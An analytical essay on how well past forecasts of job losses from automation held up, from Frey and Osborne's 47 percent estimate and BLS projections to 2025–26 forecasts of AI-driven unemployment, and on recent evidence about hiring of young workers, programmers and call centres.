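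Automation left so little of the work of telephone operators, lift operators and flight engineers that people already there could take it on. Callers dialled, passengers pressed a button, and pilots monitored the fuel. In radiology, by contrast, the tasks that remain after software has read an image still need a doctor with years of training.

Sustained demand protected jobs less consistently. Growing demand for calls kept the number of telephone operators up for half a century, because people still handled part of the work, such as enquiries and private switchboards. Demand for calculation grew far faster, but it didn't preserve the job of human computer, because machines left almost no calculation for people to do.

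Underground train drivers are an exception to the pattern. Their role is narrow, driving is their main task, and the trains run on rails in tunnels. London's Victoria line opened in 1968 with trains that drove themselves between stations, while a person in the cab worked the doors and pressed the buttons to start. Kobe and Lille opened driverless lines in the early 1980s. Yet most metro lines, including the Victoria line, still have someone in the cab. A forecaster in 1968 could have ticked every item on the list and still have been wrong about London's train drivers for nearly sixty years. Converting an old line can require platform doors, new signals and another way to get passengers out of a tunnel in an emergency, and drivers' unions can shut down a city by striking. Removing the driver also saves little per passenger, because a train carries hundreds of people, whereas an elevator operator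 moved perhaps a dozen at a time.

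## Forecasts that covered hundreds of occupations at once

Since 2013, researchers have published estimates for nearly every occupation in the United States, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics has made such projections for much longer. These lists include ordinary occupations as well as famous ones, so they are a fairer sample of predictions than well-known quotations. Enough time has passed to check several of them.

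### How Frey and Osborne reached 47 percent

The best-known list comes from *The Future of Employment* (2013), by Frey and his Oxford colleague Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher. They concluded that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Coelli and Borland go through the method stage by stage in *Behind the headline number* (2019).

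Frey and Osborne began with 702 occupations in O*NET, a US government database that describes and rates the work people do. At an Oxford workshop, they and a group of machine-learning experts read the descriptions of the 70 occupations they felt surest about. They marked an occupation as automatable if computer-controlled equipment could do all its tasks, assuming that any data the equipment needed would be available. They marked 37 of the 70 as automatable.

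Next they chose nine O*NET ratings to represent three "bottlenecks", abilities that they expected machines to acquire slowly:

| Bottleneck | O*NET ratings |
|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity; manual dexterity; cramped or awkward work spaces |
| Creative intelligence | Originality; fine arts |
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness; negotiation; persuasion; assisting and caring for others |

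Frey and Osborne then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort cases, to predict the 70 marks from the nine ratings. For any other occupation, it in effect estimated the probability that the experts would have marked that occupation automatable. They ran it on all 702 occupations and called those with a probability of 0.7 or more "high risk". These occupations accounted for 47 percent of American jobs in 2010. The 47 percent figure is therefore closer to an expert survey extended to more occupations by software than to a measurement of what machines can do.

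Some of the experts' judgments look wrong. They rated accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although the job includes interviewing a client's staff and advising on how to keep accounts. The assumption that data would be available also ignored the work of collecting it, which matters in many professional jobs.

Occupations rated as needing more manual dexterity tended to get a higher probability of automation, even though dexterity was supposed to be an obstacle. Coelli and Borland suggest that this is because manual jobs usually score low on originality and social skills. With only 70 examples, the classifier had little chance of separating these effects.

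The headline also depends on the arbitrary cut-off of 0.7. Coelli and Borland recalculated the share of jobs at high risk, leaving out the self-employed:

| Cut-off for "high risk" | Share of jobs |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 64% |
| 0.70 | 48% |
| 0.80 | 43% |
| 0.90 | 31% |
| 0.95 | 17% |

### What the number meant

Frey and Osborne say their 47 percent figure estimates what machines could do, though critics often treat it as a failed forecast of job losses. The paper supports their account: "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." Of the five conditions, they estimated capability and coverage but not deployment, demand or adaptation.

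Yet they also encouraged the stronger reading. They wrote that computers were likely to replace workers in high-probability occupations "relatively soon", and that readers could treat the probabilities as a rough timeline. On that timeline, automation would come in two waves with a plateau between them, because few occupations had probabilities in the middle. Coelli and Borland point out that a classifier of this kind, trained on roughly equal numbers of 1s and 0s, tends to push its results towards 0 or 1 anyway. The gap in the middle is therefore poor evidence of a plateau.

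About ten years later, Frey and Osborne returned to the subject in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*. They accepted that language models had weakened the creative and social bottlenecks to automation, particularly in online interactions, but thought face-to-face work was still hard to automate. They also expected AI to let less experienced people do work such as writing, and the added competition could lower pay without reducing the number of workers.

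The best-known alternative estimate, by Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn, is far lower, with only 9 percent of American jobs at high risk of automation. They argued that people with the same job title do different tasks, so a machine that could replace one accountant might not replace another. They used a survey in which workers described their tasks, related the answers to Frey and Osborne's probabilities, and estimated a probability for each worker.

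Much of the difference between the 47 percent and 9 percent estimates may come from the data, although many people cite the lower figure as a correction of the higher one. The workers' survey sorted people into 39 broad occupational groups. Suppose one group contains two occupations of equal size, with automation probabilities of 0.95 and 0.15. Half the workers are above the 0.7 cut-off for high risk. If the data don't separate the two occupations, every worker gets a probability close to the average of 0.55, and nobody is at high risk. Coelli and Borland think this averaging explains most of the gap, and differences between workers in the same occupation explain little of it.

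### The risk scores and later employment

Estimates of what machines could do may still help to predict which occupations shrink. To test this, Coelli and Borland compared the automation probabilities with employment growth in 701 occupations between 2013 and 2018. High-risk occupations grew by about 7.4 percent and the others by 10.9 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Across the full range of probabilities, an increase from 0 to 1 was associated with 6.6 percentage points less growth, which is unlikely to be due to chance, but the probabilities explained only about 2 percent of the variation in growth between occupations.

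Economists already had a simpler way to predict which jobs computers would affect, based on whether the work was routine. Once Coelli and Borland controlled for this, Frey and Osborne's scores did not reliably improve the prediction. Routine office and sales jobs grew by only about 1 percent, while the other broad groups grew by 11 to 12 percent. The scores were right about the general direction mainly because Frey and Osborne gave high scores to routine office work, which economists knew was vulnerable before 2013. The test also covered only five years, while the forecast was for ten or twenty.

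ITIF, which favours automation, made a rougher check that ran to the end of 2021. Its *Oops* (2022) reports that occupations with higher risk scores tended to do worse, but the correlation was only 0.26, so the scores accounted for roughly 7 percent of the variation. Insurance underwriters, rated among the occupations at greatest risk, grew by 16.4 percent, while recreational therapists, whom Frey and Osborne rated safest of all, shrank by 8.9 percent. The check is a fair test of the ranking, but its title is less fair, because it says that "the predicted 47 percent of job loss" didn't happen, and Frey and Osborne had not predicted that loss.

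In *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (2019), Scholl and Hanson examined what happens to workers when their jobs become more automated. They used 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 kinds of job were between 1999 and 2019. Hanson summarises the results in *No Recent Automation Revolution*, a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. Twenty-five simple job features explained more than half of the differences in automation, and the best single predictor was whether equipment set the pace of work. The features that predicted automation did not change over the twenty years, though they might have if AI had started to automate new kinds of work.

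Jobs that became more automated did not, on average, gain or lose pay or employment. Hanson added in 2025 that five more years of data had changed little. The result fits the earlier cases in which demand or new tasks offset the labour that machines saved. It is weaker evidence than it appears, because expert ratings of automation are imprecise, and errors in them would hide a real effect. The average can also be zero if automation severely harmed some occupations and helped others grow.

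The most recent test comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, compared Frey and Osborne's scores with a newer measure called AI applicability. Microsoft researchers had built that measure from 200,000 conversations that people had with its Copilot chatbot in 2024. It rates how much of an occupation's work people use the chatbot for, and how successfully. Broady and her colleagues took 70 occupations from the top and bottom of the Microsoft list and grouped them by their older risk scores:

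| Frey and Osborne's risk | Occupations | Number that shrank, 2019–24 | Average change in employment | Average change in pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 36 | 21 | −3% | +26% |
| Moderate | 18 | 11 | −6% | +21% |
| Low | 16 | 8 | +8% | +22% |

The averages count every occupation equally, however many people it employs. Employment of fashion models grew by 131 percent, and without them the high-risk average would be about −6 percent, the same as the moderate-risk average. Low-risk occupations did better than the rest, so the old scores again had some predictive value. But the 70 occupations are not a random sample, and the pandemic disrupted employment in the middle of the period.

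Total employment grew 4 percent in the occupations where AI was most applicable and fell about 1 percent in those where it was least applicable. This doesn't show that forecasts based on AI applicability fail, because the measure dates from the end of the period, and few people used language models at work for most of those years.

The two measures often differ on which occupations are exposed. Frey and Osborne gave roofers a 0.90 probability of automation and writers 0.04. On AI applicability, writers scored 0.45, close to the top of the list, and roofers scored 0.01. The 2013 experts had sensibly listed creativity, social skill and dexterity as obstacles to automation, but the classifier treated dexterity almost as a sign that a job could be automated. Software was then able to write long before robots could work on a roof.

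Frey and Osborne's longer deadline is 2033, so it is too early to judge their forecast as a claim about what machines can do. They correctly expected machines to improve by learning from data, but the machines improved at different work than they had predicted.

### Twenty-seven occupations and a base rate

Handel's article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the source of the earlier figures for American translators, compares the growth of 27 occupations between 2008 and 2018 with the Bureau's projections. He separated occupations that only AI and advanced robots were likely to affect, such as truck drivers and cleaners, from those that older computing had already changed, such as cashiers and tax preparers.

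| | Projected growth, 2008–18 | Actual growth, 2008–18 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 occupations exposed mainly to AI and robots | 8.7% | 13.9% |
| 17 occupations also exposed to older computing | 7.1% | 2.7% |
| All 27 | 7.8% | 7.5% |
| All American jobs | 10.1% | 6.6% |

The occupations used as examples of what AI and robots would do grew about twice as fast as the whole economy. In 2012 a San Francisco start-up demonstrated a machine that it said could make 350 hamburgers an hour, and some writers concluded that fast-food jobs could fall by 25 to 50 percent by about 2030. Fast-food jobs rose by nearly 30 percent between 2008 and 2018. Robot vacuum cleaners went on sale in 2002, but the number of maids and housekeepers fell by only 0.3 percent over the same decade. Vacuuming takes up a fair part of their time, so anyone who simply counted automated tasks would have predicted a larger fall.

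Handel also calculated how often occupations shrink quickly for any reason. An occupation that loses 25 percent of its jobs each decade loses 44 percent in twenty years (1 − 0.75² ≈ 0.44), which is close to the famous 47 percent. Of the 669 occupations he could follow from 1999 to 2018, about 15 percent shrank at least that fast. Those occupations held only 9 percent of all jobs in 1999, because small occupations are more likely to shrink sharply than large ones.

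The 15 percent is a useful starting point for judging new forecasts. Based on the record, a forecast that an occupation will lose a quarter of its jobs in ten years has roughly a one in seven chance of being right, before considering any evidence about the technology.

Writers on automation seem to have been no better than chance at picking the occupations that would shrink. Of the 26 occupations they picked that have employment figures for 2008–18, only four (15 percent) lost a quarter or more of their jobs: surgeons, programmers, journalists and telemarketers. Handel thinks robots probably had nothing to do with the decline in surgeons. The sample is small, and many of the writers were looking further ahead than 2018, so their picks may look more accurate in later data.

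Many of the steepest declines were in occupations that people had stopped writing about. Between 1999 and 2018, employment fell by 80 percent among word processors and typists, 83 percent among computer operators and 66 percent among sewing machine operators. Personal computers had been spreading through offices since the early 1980s, and clothing production had been moving abroad for decades. Occupations that lost more than 45 percent of their jobs lost 4.4 million in total, equal to 3.8 percent of all jobs in 1999.

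Handel's data end before language models came into wide use. They are good evidence against the claim that robots and machine learning were already destroying jobs quickly in the 2010s, but they can't rule out a faster decline in employment later.

### Official projections and their errors

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes ten-year projections for about 800 occupations. Students, career advisers and state governments use them. The Bureau's staff extend past trends in each industry and in the mix of occupations it employs, then adjust the results where they find convincing evidence that those trends will change.

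For the 26 occupations, the projections were off by an average of about 15 percentage points in either direction. The Bureau expected 17 percent more surgeons by 2018, but there were 30 percent fewer. It expected slightly fewer warehouse and freight labourers, but their number rose by 27.5 percent as online shopping grew. It projected 10 percent growth for loan officers, whose number fell by 3.5 percent, and 18 percent growth for landscapers, whose number didn't grow at all. But the projection for the group as a whole was within half a percentage point, because the errors cancelled out. The projections are much more useful to someone planning for a whole workforce than to a student choosing one occupation.

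*Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (Machovec, Rieley and Rolen, 2025) describes two decisions by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics about whether to adjust its projections for a new technology. In the early 2000s, digital cameras were clearly replacing film, though jobs in photo processing had not yet fallen. The Bureau adjusted its projection for those jobs to a 23.6 percent decline from 2004 to 2014. They actually fell by 67 percent, from 86,300 to 28,800, and only 9,200 were left in 2023. In the 2010s, the Bureau made no adjustment for driverless trucks because it thought regulation and safety concerns would delay them, and the number of truck drivers kept rising.

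The Bureau predicted the direction correctly both times. Its caution worked well for trucks, where deployment was slow, but badly for film. Digital cameras removed the need to develop film, and customers could switch by buying one, without waiting for photo labs to change.

Two assumptions limit what the projections can show about AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace, and the Bureau warns that its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology advances much faster. The Bureau also assumes full employment in the final year, so its totals can't predict mass unemployment and aren't evidence against it.

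### How the 2025–35 edition treats AI

In its latest projections, published on 27 August 2026, the Bureau expects total employment to grow by 3.5 percent, from 170.3 million jobs in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035. It expects AI to reduce demand for office and administrative staff, who are projected to lose 752,100 jobs (4 percent), and to contribute to a 1.4 percent fall in sales jobs. It also expects AI to create work for data scientists, whose numbers are projected to grow by 35 percent, and for the people who build and run power plants for data centres.

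These figures are close to those from a year earlier, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected a loss of 761,900 office jobs, or 3.9 percent, for 2024–34. Projected growth in computer and mathematical occupations changed more, falling from 10.1 to 7.3 percent. Some projections changed by larger amounts over several editions. The Bureau expected paralegal jobs to grow by 10.4 percent between 2019 and 2029, but by only 0.2 percent between 2024 and 2034. It cut projected growth for interpreters and translators from 20 percent to 1.7 percent.

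Employment in some exposed occupations may already be falling faster than the Bureau expects. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses in Roles Exposed to AI* (2026) followed 18 occupations that the Bureau had flagged as exposed, which together had about 10 million jobs. Between May 2024 and May 2025, employment in them fell 0.2 percent, while total employment rose 0.8 percent. One of the 18, medical secretaries, was growing quickly along with the rest of health care. Employment in the other 17 fell 1.6 percent, according to the Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses in roles exposed to AI*.

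If that rate continued for ten years, the 17 occupations would lose about 15 percent of their jobs. Among the occupations the Bureau listed as likely to be affected by AI, procurement clerks had the steepest projected decline, at 8.7 percent over the decade. One year is a weak basis for a ten-year trend, and office jobs were declining before AI. But a method that relies on past trends would be slow to reflect a sudden change.

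Alongside the projections, the Bureau of Labor Statistics released a separate rating of each occupation's exposure to AI. The rating combines five outside measures, according to the Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026). Three estimate what AI could do or assist with, and two use records of what people ask Anthropic's and Microsoft's chatbots to do. The Bureau ranked occupations on each measure, took the median rank within each of these two groups, and used the results to sort occupations into four categories from low to very high exposure.

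The ratings are relative, so an occupation can be rated "low" even if AI can do many of its tasks. All three estimates of what AI could do are based on its abilities as of mid-2023 or earlier. All five measures treat tasks as separate, so they don't account for how a job can survive because one of its tasks still needs a person. The Bureau states plainly that exposure is not a forecast of job loss. Frey and Osborne had said the same of their own estimate, but less prominently.

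The Upjohn Institute's *Horrigan returns to BLS to present AI and future of work research* notes that the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2024–34 projections show employment growing in all four quartiles of exposure to AI. This is weak reassurance because the projections assume that AI will change work no faster than earlier technologies did.

### Asking AI researchers

In a 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues asked 352 machine-learning researchers when machines would be able to do whole occupations better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone adopted the machines. The same survey produced the date for translation that proved about right. Like Frey and Osborne's estimate, the answers about occupations are forecasts of what machines can do, so they can't be scored against the number of jobs.

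| What machines would do | Median forecast | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee | About 2022 | Missed the date |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | On time |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | On time |
| Drive a truck | 2027 | Not yet due |
| Work in a shop | 2031 | Not yet due |
| Work as a surgeon | 2053 | Not yet due |

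Language models could write the essay by 2023, about three years earlier than predicted. No robot could fold laundry at a shop worker's speed by the end of 2023, when the 30 percent margin ran out. The researchers were too optimistic about automating manual tasks and too cautious about writing, the same mistake that the Oxford classifier made with roofers and writers. They were even more cautious about mathematics, expecting machines to match the best students in the Putnam, an American university contest, in about 2050. AI systems did so by late 2025.

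The answers about all work at once were much less stable. Asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, the researchers gave a median of 45 years, but they gave about 120 years for machines to be able to fully take over every occupation, even though an occupation is only a collection of tasks. When Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 researchers, the date for every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey. The date for every occupation was 2116, 48 years earlier than in 2022. The forecasts shifted this much after the release of one product, ChatGPT, so they are little help in choosing a career.

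## What the record implies for forecasts of AI job displacement

Forecasters in late 2026 disagree by more than ten years about when AI will be able to do all human work. They also disagree about the next few years. The best-known warning of mass unemployment and one of the least alarming forecasts come from the same company.

### Five forecasts and their dates

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that AI "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and raise unemployment to 10–20 percent within one to five years. The quoted words are a paraphrase from Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports his later statements. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". That May he suggested that people would do the last tenth of a job and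 produce ten times as much. A month later he said lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that he did not expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year later, "at least not because of AI."

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shortened his forecast for expert-level AI during 2026. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he was "moderately bearish in the short term" (Patel, 2025). On 13 November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he predicted AI systems "at least as good as the best human experts in every field" by 2030, and plausibly in 2027 (Patel, 2026). Earlier that year, he would have said such systems were at least "the better part of a decade" away.

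Two weeks later Patel interviewed Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project for *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He thinks there is about a 20 percent chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 percent.

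| Forecast | What it predicts | When to score it |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, May 2025 | 10–20% unemployment and half of entry-level office jobs gone by May 2030 | November 2031, with a 30% margin |
| McCrory, July 2026 | No noticeable rise in US unemployment because of AI | July 2027 |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field by 2030 | March 2032, with a 30% margin after the end of 2030 |
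| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | Full automation of AI research, slightly more likely than not in 2027 | End of 2027 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation, median 2040 | End of 2027 for his nearer predictions |

Only Amodei and McCrory made forecasts about jobs. Amodei hedged his forecast with "could", so on a strict reading his timing can't be scored, as with General Arnold's remark that the next war "may" need no pilots. If we ignore the hedge, the unemployment figure is easy to check, but nobody publishes an official count of entry-level office jobs. A deep recession could also raise unemployment to 10 percent even if AI played no part, and the forecast would then be right on timing despite being wrong about the mechanism.

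McCrory's "noticeably" needs a number too. Unemployment was 4.2 percent in June 2026, so half a percentage point more would be a reasonable threshold.

Erdil thinks full automation is as likely to come after 2040 as before it, so no single date could prove him wrong. He also made two predictions that are easier to test. By the end of 2027, he expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online game shop, and AI that can control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. The researchers surveyed in 2016 had expected robots to fold laundry by about 2022.

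Reporters still turn claims about tasks into claims about jobs, as they did with Dostert's claim in 1954. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg said Meta would probably have an AI that year that could write code like "a sort of mid-level engineer". Axios reported this as a claim that "mid-level coders will be unnecessary soon". Zuckerberg did expect AI to reduce the need for human programmers eventually, but he gave no date.

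### What the forecasters argue and what they assume

| Forecaster | Argues for | Assumes or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Rapid gains in capability | Coverage, fast deployment, too little growth in demand, little adaptation |
| Patel and Kokotajlo | Rapid gains in capability, and wider coverage as AI speeds up its own development | Deployment, demand and adaptation, which a claim about ability doesn't need |
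| Erdil | Slower gains in capability | Whether "full automation" means that machines could do all work or that employers use them for it |
| McCrory | Gaps in coverage | That the gaps won't close within a year |

Amodei described one "very possible" future in which the economy grows by 10 percent a year and 20 percent of people have no job. Five years of that growth would raise output by 61 percent. If unemployment rose from 4 to 20 percent over the same period and everyone else worked the same hours, total hours worked would fall by 17 percent. Output per hour would then have to grow by about 14 percent a year, compared with a long-run American average of roughly 2 percent. Machines would have to be able to do the work, and nearly every large employer would have to reorganise around them at the same time.

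McCrory's main evidence is that no occupation in the government's O*NET database has all its tasks handled by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：AI没有导致失业率的增加* (2026), a Chinese report on his essay, lists coordinating people, meeting them face to face and working with physical things among the tasks that remain. He also found that Claude produces more complex work for users with more expertise, which suggests that AI and expertise are complements. These findings are a good argument against roles vanishing soon, but a weaker one against employers needing fewer people to fill them.

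McCrory limited his judgement to twelve months and, as few forecasters do, named in advance two signs that would count against it. One is unemployment rising faster in jobs highly exposed to AI than in other jobs. The other is human expertise adding less when people work with AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own.

In September 2026 his team published a model of the American economy in 2030. Users of Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* answer five questions: which tasks AI can do, how much people use it, how much it does by itself, how much more productive it makes people, and how long people take to find a new job. The first four roughly match capability, coverage and deployment. None of them asks how much more of an occupation's output customers would buy at a lower price, and some of the economists who reviewed the model doubted that exposed occupations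 would shrink at all. Brown (2026), in *How AI might reshape the economy*, gives the results for three scenarios:

| By 2030 | Share of tasks using AI | Effect on GDP | Unemployment | White-collar employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | +1.6% | Little effect | Little effect |
| Substantial | 12% | +8.3% | 4.6% | About −4% |
| Extreme | Nearly a third | +32% | Nearly 12% | More than −20% |

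These are "what if" calculations without probabilities, so nobody can score them as forecasts, but they help in judging Amodei's forecast. Only the extreme scenario produces unemployment within his 10–20 percent range, and only in the lower half. Anthropic says that scenario would probably require AI that improves itself and rapid adoption. Barring a recession, then, Amodei's figure depends on the fast progress that Patel expects and Erdil doubts. The model leaves out recessions, government policy and advanced robots, so actual unemployment could be higher or lower than in any of the scenarios.

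### Why the past may be a poor guide

The best reason to doubt that the historical record is a good guide to AI is that earlier machines were specialised. A dial exchange could connect calls but couldn't type, so young women who might have become operators became typists instead. A general AI system that answers a company's phones can also write its letters and check its invoices. It may also learn the new tasks that the technology creates. In the extreme scenario, AI creates almost no new office tasks for people. Anthropic (2026) warned in its economic policy framework that AI "may become a general substitute for human labor", with effects that many people would find hard to absorb.

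If AI makes machines able to do nearly everything, people will lose what has usually protected them, which is the tasks machines left to them in their old jobs and the new jobs elsewhere. The record of the last two centuries would be little help in forecasting such an economy, because machines have never been that capable.

Software can also spread faster than machinery. An office can start using a new model on the day of its release, while factories took decades to switch to electric motors. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites surveys in which close to half of American workers were using AI within about three years of ChatGPT's release. But reorganising a company around a tool is much harder than using it, and by mid-2026 only about a fifth of American firms were using AI in their operations, according to 凤凰网.

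The third reason is that experts have recently underestimated what AI can do. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed to start worrying once AI solved major mathematical problems. He concludes in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) that "the wild prophecies have come true". According to Patel, a leading model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and models could barely solve school competition problems in 2024. They reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and in the autumn of 2026 an OpenAI system solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

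Mathematics suits this kind of progress because a computer can check a proof, so a system can try thousands of approaches and find out which ones work. Patel argues that AI research is similar, since a new training method either produces a better model or doesn't. He cites the independent evaluator METR, which found that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because the company used AI in its research. Many office tasks can't be checked this way. A manager may not find out for years whether a hiring decision or a marketing plan was a good one. The advances in mathematics are therefore strong evidence about programming and AI research, but weaker evidence about most other jobs.

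Economists are taking these arguments more seriously. In July 2026 more than 200 economists, executives and researchers, including Daron Acemoglu, Paul Krugman and Joseph Stiglitz, signed an open letter about a possible economic transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution" (Fortune, 2026). They asked governments to fund research and prepare safeguards.

### What still holds AI back

Even Patel, who expects AI to match every expert by 2030, calls it "totally wrong" to think that a current system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work, because such systems lack basic abilities to learn (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel, 2026).

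In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on its own staff's work and found that none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also rated their own output above better human work, so a company can't rely on a model to check its own work. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. Epoch's work is also unusually demanding, and an employer with lower standards might already accept an 82 percent result.

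OpenAI's figures show that its AI agents are improving quickly but still have limits. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the company estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, up from 23 percent in March. The October rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. Staff chose which tasks to hand over, so the rate for all their work could be lower.

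A job contains many such tasks, and errors accumulate. If a project required five in a row and an agent had a 46 percent chance of completing each one, it would finish the project unaided about 2 percent of the time. At 79 percent per task, it would finish 31 percent of the time. A researcher who steps in after each failure greatly raises those odds, which is one reason OpenAI still employs researchers. But better models could raise them too, and at 98 percent per task, an agent would finish the project unaided about 90 percent of the time.

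Cost also matters. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI pays less than list price for its own models, and its researchers are paid enough that saving their time is worth a lot. An insurance company would not spend nearly that much to speed up a claims clerk. Delmar Harder's payback test at Ford still applies to AI agents, though the price of a given level of performance may fall.

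Other limits on job displacement, such as legal liability, physical work and growing demand, have little to do with how capable the models are. None is permanent, since laws change and robots improve, but they usually change more slowly than software. They are therefore good reasons to doubt forecasts of displacement by 2028, but less so by 2045.

### Programmers write more code, but customers don't get much more software

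Programming is the office job in which AI has improved fastest, so its effects should appear there early. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm whose managers had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer did double, and the share the firm later reversed did not rise. But developers can also meet a target for pull requests by splitting their work into smaller pieces, so their output may have grown by less.

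A second study, by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. This fits the weak-links argument, because programmers produce code much faster but people still have to decide what to build, review the code and find users for the software.

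The findings of the two studies conflict less than their headline numbers appear to, because one study counted an intermediate product and the other also counted finished ones. We can't infer from either study how many programmers firms will need. If people want 30 percent more software and AI halves the human time per release, the number of programmers needed will fall by 35 percent (1.3 × 0.5 = 0.65). If the time per release falls by a fifth instead, the number will rise by 4 percent (1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04).

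### Hiring of young people has fallen, but total employment hasn't

The largest American study uses records from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, total employment at these firms rose by 6 percent, and even the most exposed group grew by 4 percent.

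Workers aged 22 to 25 did worse. Their employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed groups is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15 percent. It opened mainly because firms hired fewer young people, and it appeared mostly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

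The study can't prove that AI was the cause. *Looking for the Ladder*, published by the Washington think tank EIG in response to an earlier version of the study, attributes the gap to the sharp rise in interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and that it remains when they control for each occupation's exposure to interest rates. Their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), acknowledges that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and that national surveys show smaller gaps than the ADP data. It also reports that results that account for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how the researchers set up the calculation.

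In France, *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, Banque de France, 8 October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had also fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the reduction at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28 percent fall in junior hiring in office occupations and says that jobs people can do from home are easier to automate. Yet firms that reported using AI intensively had about the same total employment as other firms.

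Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). In the United States, McCrory found that unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose tasks are often automated with Claude.

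Call centres provide the clearest case of falling employment. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026), by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, puts employment 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. At the present rate, the industry would lose about 17 percent of its jobs in ten years. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots. In the middle-income countries studied, half of the workers who leave call centre jobs find other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. But The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that contact centre and business process firms in the Philippines added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to their industry association. Some of the loss in rich countries may therefore be work that moved abroad.

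### Why the studies disagree

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from counting different things. A firm with 1,000 employees might lose 150 and hire 150 each year. If workers become nervous about finding another job, only 108 may leave, and the firm needs only 108 replacements. Hiring has fallen by 28 percent, but the firm still employs 1,000 people. This fits France, where fewer contracts began and fewer ended. It also fits McCrory's description of an American labour market with few hires and few layoffs, in which beginners suffer first.

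Unemployment figures for each occupation can leave out those beginners. Government statisticians classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who looked for a programming job and never found one doesn't count as an unemployed programmer. McCrory's result and the Stanford result can therefore both be right.

The studies also make different comparisons. The Canadian finding that hiring fell in jobs with little exposure to AI points to a general slowdown. The American study compares exposed jobs with less exposed ones, which removes much of the effect of any general slowdown and isolates any extra loss in exposed jobs. But exposed jobs tend to go to graduates, so a slump in graduate hiring would produce the same pattern even if AI played no part. Controlling for education removes that problem but may also remove part of AI's real effect, since AI is good at the written knowledge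 graduates learn. The data can't yet separate these explanations.

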